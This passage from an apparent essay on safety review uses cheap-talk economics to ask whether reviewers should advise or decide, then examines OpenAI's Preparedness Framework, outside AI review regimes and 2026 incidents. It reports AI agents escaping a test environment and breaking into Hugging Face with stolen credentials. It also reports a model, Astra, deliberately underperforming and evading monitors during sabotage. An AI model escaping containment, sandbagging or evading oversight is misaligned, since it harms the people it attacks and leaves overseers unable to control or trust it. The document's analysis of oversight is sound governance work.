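| 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

When there are at least two ranges, the second part of the formula alone is at least *b*², so the manager always loses more by taking advice than by letting the reviewer decide. Keeping the decision is better only when *b* is above about 0.29. By then there is a single range, so her report gives him no information and he does best to ignore it and choose 0.5. A neutral mediator wouldn't help much. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the best possible one would leave a loss of *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.030 instead of 0.031 when *b* is 0.1.

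Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) reached the same conclusion more generally. The person in charge should hand the decision to a better-informed expert unless the conflict of interest between them is large compared with the uncertainty of the person in charge. Keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) disputes this. In its model, a veto can be better even when the conflict is small, because the expert then avoids proposing some poor projects.

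### What the model leaves out

The table shows the manager's losses. That is reasonable if he wants what is best for everyone, but the case for a hold starts from the worry that he doesn't. If the reviewer's ideal is the right one for the public and *b* = 0.1, the public loses nothing when she decides. It loses about 0.041 when she only advises, because the manager is both poorly informed and aiming too low. We can't tell from the mathematics which of the two is biased.

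Safety reviewers can also often show their evidence. The introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models in which the listener can verify what an expert shows him, so the expert can withhold information but not lie. Real reviews usually involve both kinds of communication. An engineer can photograph a crack, but her view of how many more dives the hull will survive is partly a judgement. The more of her case she can prove, the less the manager has to discount it, and the weaker this argument for letting her decide.

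Advice also works better between people who deal with each other repeatedly. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), two such people who care enough about the future can sustain truthful advice if the listener compromises, moving at most halfway towards what the adviser wants. With *b* = 0.1, the manager's loss from compromising would be at most 0.0025, much less than either figure in the table. A chief engineer and a plant manager who work together for years might reach such an understanding, but an inspector who visits once could not.

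Many safety decisions are also closer to yes or no than to a number between 0 and 1. With only two options, the adviser can't exaggerate slightly. Garfagnini and colleagues found that in such cases an uninformed decision-maker gets the same result from taking advice as from handing over the decision, provided the adviser's bias is small. This fits the invented example, where a manager who bore the whole cost of an accident would stop after a flag whether or not it was binding. When the decision-maker has his own information, they found that taking advice does at least as well as letting the adviser decide the borderline cases.

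Advice can fail simply because the expert and the person in charge both expect it to. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes a situation in which the expert learns nothing because she expects to be ignored, and the person in charge ignores her recommendation because the expert has learned nothing. Neither can fix this alone, but giving the expert the decision removes the problem, since her work then always affects the outcome.

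A hold is also weaker than the delegation in these models, where the expert chooses the action. A reviewer with a hold can only block one, like an ethics board that can stop a study but can't make the university run it, so the harm from a mistaken hold depends on what happens while it lasts. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2004) proved that a person in charge who lets an expert propose and keeps only a veto can reach any outcome that the expert's incentives allow, if he chooses the right default to take effect when he uses the veto. His proof covers a boss's veto, but the default matters just as much for a reviewer's hold. If a hold over the sticky valve means running the plant at half pressure instead of shutting it down, a false alarm does less harm and the engineer can raise a concern more easily.

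The models also leave out the reviewer who stays silent because her finding would be binding. A memo that might start a conversation is easier to send than one that will shut a plant. In the example with a 10% false-alarm rate, obeying every flag saves 320 in accidents and costs 114 in delays, a net gain of 206. If the power to stop work made the reviewer nervous enough to raise only half her flags, the gain would fall to 103. Advice would produce the same gain if she raised every flag and the manager followed half of them. So anyone choosing a binding hold should first find out how often managers accept advice now.

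Experiments suggest that advisers are more open than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than would maximize their own payoff. When the team gave the adviser's role to eight language models under ordinary instructions, most reported the true number plus their bias, which a listener can subtract. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most people were somewhat reluctant to lie, and decision-makers partly discounted the recommendations. Telling decision-makers about the adviser's incentives can help, but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

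### Formal and real authority

The right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this right, which it calls formal authority, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are good. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal without understanding it, because choosing blindly herself could be much worse.

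Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the boss succeeds 20% of the time and the subordinate 80%, independently of each other. She has formal authority in every case, but he controls the choice in the 64% of cases where he succeeds and she fails.

The FAA was in a similar position with Boeing. It could refuse a certificate, but it had few engineers to oversee the Boeing staff who did most of the checking. A reviewer who has the power to stop work but too few staff may end up signing whatever the company gives her. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards. They mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have time only to approve it. A safety reviewer brought in late has the same problem.

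The boss faces a trade-off even if she has plenty of time. The more often she knows enough to overrule her subordinate, the less he gains from investigating, so he does less of it. Giving him formal authority encourages him to investigate, but she loses control over how he uses what he learns. This supports giving a safety engineer the power to impose a hold, because the engineer has more reason to spend a week testing valves if she can act on the result.

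Formal authority also affects what people disclose. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from his boss's may hide information that would help her investigate, because she can overrule him once she is informed. If he had the final say, he would lose nothing by telling her. The candour argument is the same, with the project team as the subordinate and the reviewer as the boss. A hold encourages the reviewer to look harder but also gives the team a reason to hide things from her, so it works best alongside a duty to disclose, such as the one Congress imposed on aircraft makers in 2020.

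Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets work begin without her approval but can stop it later at a high cost. She stops it only when carrying on would cause a greater loss, so she tolerates smaller mistakes. A safety agency that can halt a running plant but doesn't approve its start has this weaker kind of control.

In the model, no project goes ahead when nobody knows anything, but in safety review, a plant manager who doesn't understand the engineer's memo can start the plant anyway. His ignorance therefore gives her no real authority unless he needs her signature to start the plant.

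An organisation can make a reviewer's authority binding on some decisions and advisory on others. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, studied a boss who depends on a biased expert for two related activities. When the activities complement each other, giving the expert control of one can make her advice on the other more informative, sometimes enough to make up for the boss's loss of control. At the chemical plant, the manager might give the engineer binding authority over the relief valves and keep the decision about operating pressure, where he would still need her advice.

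## Safety review inside AI companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, has the final say on a few questions. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm and decides whether unclear cases need review. The group only advises on whether to release a model.

These rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to harm on that scale: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

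OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each type of risk. A High model would make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical model would create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate an attack on a reasonably well-protected target, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and to having them during development if a model is Critical.

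### From test results to a release

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on Monday, and tests suggest that it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. That would put the model at the High level. The review then runs like this:

1. Staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
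3. Staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the residual risk.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and sends its recommendation to management.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk.

Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, already had a similar pair of reports in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote.

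The tests in the first step are meant to show the most an attacker could do with the model, so staff use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

At the fourth step, the group has three choices. If it is confident in the safeguards, it can recommend release. It can ask for more evidence about how well they work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions that would be enough.

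To make the first choice, the group has to be confident that the model is safe enough, which puts the burden of proof where Thiokol's engineers wanted it before *Challenger*'s launch. But the group cannot simply recommend against release. Even when it finds the safeguards insufficient, it is supposed to suggest terms on which the release could go ahead. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is reasonable to ask of any reviewer, but it makes the group think about the schedule while it is still judging the danger.

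### A group that cannot "filibuster"

OpenAI's management appoints the members of its safety advisory group for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI says it uses short terms to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. But a member who wants another term has a reason not to challenge management too much, and a chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can replace its members within a year.

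Under the framework, the chief executive can also decide without the group's participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". There is a good argument for this clause, because without it the group could block a release by never finishing its review, a power nobody had agreed to give it. But the clause also lets the chief executive decide before he has heard a recommendation, in which case he hasn't overruled anyone. A deadline for the group would have prevented endless delay while ensuring that he heard its view first.

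If he rejects a recommendation, the framework does not require him to tell the group why. The company must document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it need not say whether the group agreed. Outsiders cannot look up OpenAI's response to every recommendation, as they can with the FAA's responses to the NTSB.

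There is no separate technical authority either. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. He can therefore release a model against the rules' intent or change the rules. Like the engineer's memo in the sticky valve example, the group's recommendation is only advice, though it is better documented.

A safety group's records may matter even when the chief executive can overrule its findings. If the chief executive releases a model after the group has found the safeguards insufficient, employees can ask about the record and a court could read it. This depends on the group making its finding before the chief executive decides.

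### When the board can step in

Only the board of directors can bind the chief executive under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The chief executive doesn't have to notify the committee before a release or wait for its answer, so the directors have to notice a bad decision themselves and act in time.

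The effect of a late reversal by the board depends on how OpenAI released the model. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people will have copies that the board can't recall.

The directors may now have more power than this text suggests. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its corporate structure after a long investigation by California. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose. The framework was published six months before these concessions, so it doesn't cover all of OpenAI's obligations to the state. A company also can't drop a concession to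 an attorney general as easily as it can rewrite its own policy.

### If a rival takes fewer precautions

One clause of the framework deals with competition. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
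- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, so strict limits on OpenAI's model would then mostly inconvenience honest users.

The weak point is the word "meaningfully". In a hypothetical case, a rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%. OpenAI's model would add another 0.1 percentage points with its usual safeguards and 0.3 with looser ones. The company might decide that the extra 0.2 points aren't meaningful because they look small beside the 5%. But if ten companies reasoned this way, their looser safeguards would together add two percentage points. The condition about staying more protective doesn't prevent this, because each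 company only has to do slightly better than the most careless one.

A similar duty to acknowledge changes publicly might have exposed NASA's repeated O-ring waivers before *Challenger*'s launch. But a rival's release can also affect the outcome without the company using this clause or having to announce a change, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

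### A breach that came before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

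The Safety Advisory Group was badly placed to prevent this. It mainly reviews deployments, including those of important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The framework also allows a review during development if the company forecasts a severe risk. But the agents escaped during testing, which is how OpenAI gathers the evidence for a review, so a hold on the model's release would have come too late.

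According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. As with MCAS, the main problem seems to have been missing information, not an overruled warning.

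OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The last of these stops came after a separate escape on 20 September.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Until each workload passed a check |
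| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

These decisions were expensive, and OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". They are good evidence that its management will sometimes stop work for safety, but much weaker evidence about whether a reviewer can force it to. In its account of August, OpenAI writes "we" throughout and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board. Under the framework, the final decision would have belonged to the chief executive or his delegate, but the company hasn't said who recommended the pauses or whether anyone opposed them.

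### Stopping by default

The same August post describes a new rule that comes closer to a hold than anything in the framework. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

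Under the rule, doubt is enough to stop the work, even if the run is behind schedule. The rule has two weaknesses. The researchers who want the run to continue may be among the people judging the alarm, and the post doesn't explain who has the final say if the teams disagree.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A company under commercial pressure will have an ongoing reason to reduce the computing power spent on monitoring, so it would help to know who is allowed to narrow the monitoring and whether the safety team has to agree.

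The escape on 20 September tested the new arrangements. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's disclosure. A model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run only about three weeks earlier, after strengthening its network controls. The new controls had not closed every route out, but this time the company quickly shut down training of its most capable models.

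OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company put this control in its shared infrastructure so that research teams do not each have to build their own. Most of the delay now comes before the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and the teams then have 30 minutes to judge it. A fast agent can do a lot in that hour, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

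### Releasing a Critical model

On 7 August, while OpenAI was dealing with the breach, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which no OpenAI model had reached before. Astra had played no part in the attack.

If a model becomes Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

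By mid-August, OpenAI had paused a significant number of GPT-6 Astra's training and testing workloads until staff could move them to more secure systems. Others already met the new requirements and continued. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released it on 3 September, 27 days after first deciding that the model might be Critical.

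OpenAI was therefore setting the requirements for a Critical model when it already had one it wanted to release. The US Navy sets its submarine requirements before the work starts, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result. OpenAI may have set demanding requirements anyway, but the 2025 framework has no threshold for Critical safeguards that an outsider could compare with Astra's results.

The evidence that Astra is dangerous is fairly concrete. In one test, it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

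The evidence that the safeguards are good enough is harder to judge. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but other safeguards would still have to catch the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot work out how high Astra's true rate might be.

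OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI points out that most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are fair points, but if a model can hide bad behaviour, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of its safety.

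The framework had already covered this problem too. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI chose to disclose the ability but did not report whether the Safety Advisory Group had considered the safeguards strong enough to withstand it.

The outcome looks much like the group's third option of stronger safeguards and different release conditions. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. The group may have recommended this and the chief executive may have agreed, but neither the account of 1 September nor the safety overview mentions the group or the board, or names the person who accepted the residual risk. At NASA, the responsible manager would at least have had to accept that risk formally.

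### The rewrite so far

In August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. By the start of December the company did not seem to have published a successor, though it has published pieces that might go into one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, contains the most ambitious of these proposals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI now believes that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. At the time, it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

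On 18 November OpenAI described its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research it relies mainly on containing the model. Once employees start using a model internally, they may connect it to the wider internet, their messages and the company's code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI therefore relies more at that stage on live monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. The company expects its safety case process to slow releases.

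The main change is in timing. The 2025 framework puts its most important decision just before release, when refusing is most disruptive. Safety documents during training would let a reviewer object earlier, and they might have exposed the unmonitored testing that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has also introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use of Astra and similar models. The evaluation seems able to stop that use, although the safety overview doesn't explain who sets the pass mark or who can grant a waiver.

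The 2025 rule that the chief executive decides still applies. A required safety case is binding only if someone outside the team that wants to train the model can reject it.

Some of OpenAI's safety practices are no longer entirely voluntary. In May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. The company can change or drop those extra practices without asking a regulator.

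It is also unclear who now does the work behind the reviews. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the team was disbanded or, if it was, who proposed or decided it. Either way, the 2025 framework does not assign the two reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviews to any named team. Management could reorganise or shrink the staff who prepare them without breaking a rule, and the group would then have less evidence to judge.

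### When a state sues over a company's own rules

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

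These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The lawsuit may affect voluntary review in general. California argues that OpenAI misled the public by describing safeguards that it did not apply. If the court accepts that argument, a company could still reject its reviewers' advice, but it would take a legal risk if it advertised a review procedure and did not follow it. A drawback is that companies might then publish vaguer procedures. The state has also asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which the chief executive would have to obey, although he can overrule a panel he chose himself.

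### What employees told a reporter

On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

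Mills did not name her sources, so readers can't check what they know or whether they have other complaints against their employers. Not all of them work at the companies, and two dozen people cannot show how common a view is among the staff. Their fears mostly concern what executives might do next. The House investigators of the 737 MAX, by contrast, had evidence that an executive had overruled a particular recommendation.

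Some of what the sources describe matches what OpenAI has published. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people watching. OpenAI's tests had found that Astra could evade its monitors when told to. The sources are describing models more powerful than Astra, and say the problem is getting worse.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been clear that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model-training delay that allowed more time for security. As Mills reports them, neither reply addresses the claim that executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are.

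Some people would keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer the public only limited products based on them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, since the agents were running on models that OpenAI had not released. Keeping models internal could also weaken review. If a company's review is strictest just before release, a model it never intends to release gets less scrutiny, unless the company reviews internal use just as carefully.

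OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation of the policy or about how the company is implementing it, and commits the company to investigating them. But an employee who accepts that everyone followed the procedure, yet thinks the chief executive made a dangerous decision, may not have a violation to report. NASA's formal dissent process covers that kind of disagreement and sends it to higher management. At OpenAI, the directors are above the chief executive, but the framework doesn't give employees a way to take a disagreement to them. It is therefore not surprising that some employees went to a reporter. California's complaint quotes some current and former staff as warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

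### Holding back while rivals continue

A company that stops for safety can lose ground to one that doesn't. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause set it back competitively and that it did not know whether other labs were applying comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Public accounts of this delay and of OpenAI's pauses credit the companies, not a particular reviewer or executive.

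Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed limits that would apply to every company. Before a model passed an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The companies could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. This would counter the incentive behind the 2025 clause on careless rivals, because a company could no longer cite a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to loosen its own.

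To set the limits, OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, for example, has a perplexity of 4. An agreed number would leave a chief executive less room to argue that his model had not reached the limit.

Perplexity has serious problems as a safety threshold. Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between labs and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests judging a model's safeguards mainly by whether people can still monitor it, since it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Astra had gotten worse by that standard.

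The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity values to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

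## Outside review of AI models

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group and replace its members. He can't replace a government's testers, but he may not have to act on their findings. Arrangements for outside review can be compared by what a developer must do once a reviewer finds its model unsafe.

| Arrangement | Reviewer | What the developer must do the next day |
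|---|---|---|
| Government testing in the UK and US | AI Security Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing |
| US order on pre-release review, June 2026 | US government | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor | Nothing that a court would enforce |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR | Nothing, though METR may publish the finding |
| EU AI Act | A scientific panel, then the European Commission | Nothing after the panel's alert, but it must obey the Commission or risk a fine |
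| California's SB 53 | None required | Whatever its own published framework requires |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None required | Report the problem, if it counts as a safety incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor, every year from 2028 | Nothing yet, because the audits have not begun |
| China's security assessment | Government regulators | Keep the service from the public until it passes |

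### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, sometimes before release. Developers give them early access by agreement. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can warn the developer and may publish its results, but it can't delay the release. The developer may well fix the problem, because few companies want to sell a product with a known fault. But testers who depend on developers for access have to consider whether they will lose it if they write a harsh report.

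In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of frontier models before release, which Fortune (2026) describes as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. A draft from May had proposed a 90-day review. Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, and the final order allows 30 days, according to PPC Land. The shorter period gives testers less time to find a problem, but even a longer review would not be binding. A company that takes part can presumably release its model after the 30 days whatever the testers found.

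On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the auditor finds a model unsafe, the committee could press management to hold it back, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

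Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord. But he argues, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments. The submersible industry had the same problem with OceanGate, which declined a review that other companies accepted.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

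In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave them three jobs, which do not include delaying a release. They are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training process.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up. The first six evaluators, all from METR, started in October.

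| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow investigation, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second level |

If METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, it can publish that conclusion and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. METR can object to a cut in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives METR some influence over a release, but only if it publishes in time. SecureBio has less influence, because Anthropic could keep an unfavourable finding from the public by withholding approval.

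METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

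These terms are better than the ones evaluators first faced. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both commitments but thinks neither company is giving the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect.

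Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. That seems likely, though they could still find serious problems if they choose well what to read. The larger difference is that bank examiners work for an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR can only write about what it finds.

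### From an alert to an order in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a warning from outside experts can lead to a binding decision. The process starts with a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

1. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office an alert that explains why.
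2. The Commission may then demand documents and information from the developer.
3. If it needs to know more, it may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for this purpose, including its source code.
4. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it may also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

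Before the last step, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and can make binding any commitments the developer offers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce all this with fines. It can fine a developer that refuses to provide documents, give access or carry out a required measure up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The panel's alert is only advisory, like an NTSB recommendation to the FAA. But the Commission can act against a single model without writing a regulation for a whole industry, so if it is willing, it could move much faster than the FAA.

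The EU's powers to review AI models are better suited to models already on sale than to those about to be released. The panel must first learn enough about a model to suspect a danger, and the Commission must then investigate. A developer does not need approval from either before releasing a model.

### Publishing, being audited and acting on the result

A law can require a developer to publish safety information, to undergo an audit, or to act on the auditor's findings. American states have concentrated on publication. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. A developer can meet a duty to publish and still release a model whose dangers it has accurately described.

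SB 53 also imposes a limited duty to act, because the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company's written promise to postpone any release that an outside tester judged unsafe would therefore have legal force in California. But the company decides what to write in its framework, so the penalty gives it a reason to promise less.

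Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of models. OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. This separation can be reasonable, since a company may want to try out an ambitious safety practice without risking a penalty each time it changes the details. However, it means the state can enforce only the less ambitious document.

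Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit requirement from 2028. A yearly audit is a reasonable way to check whether a company keeps proper records and follows its own procedures. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because a developer may release several models between audits. An audit requirement also does not by itself oblige anyone to fix what the auditor finds.

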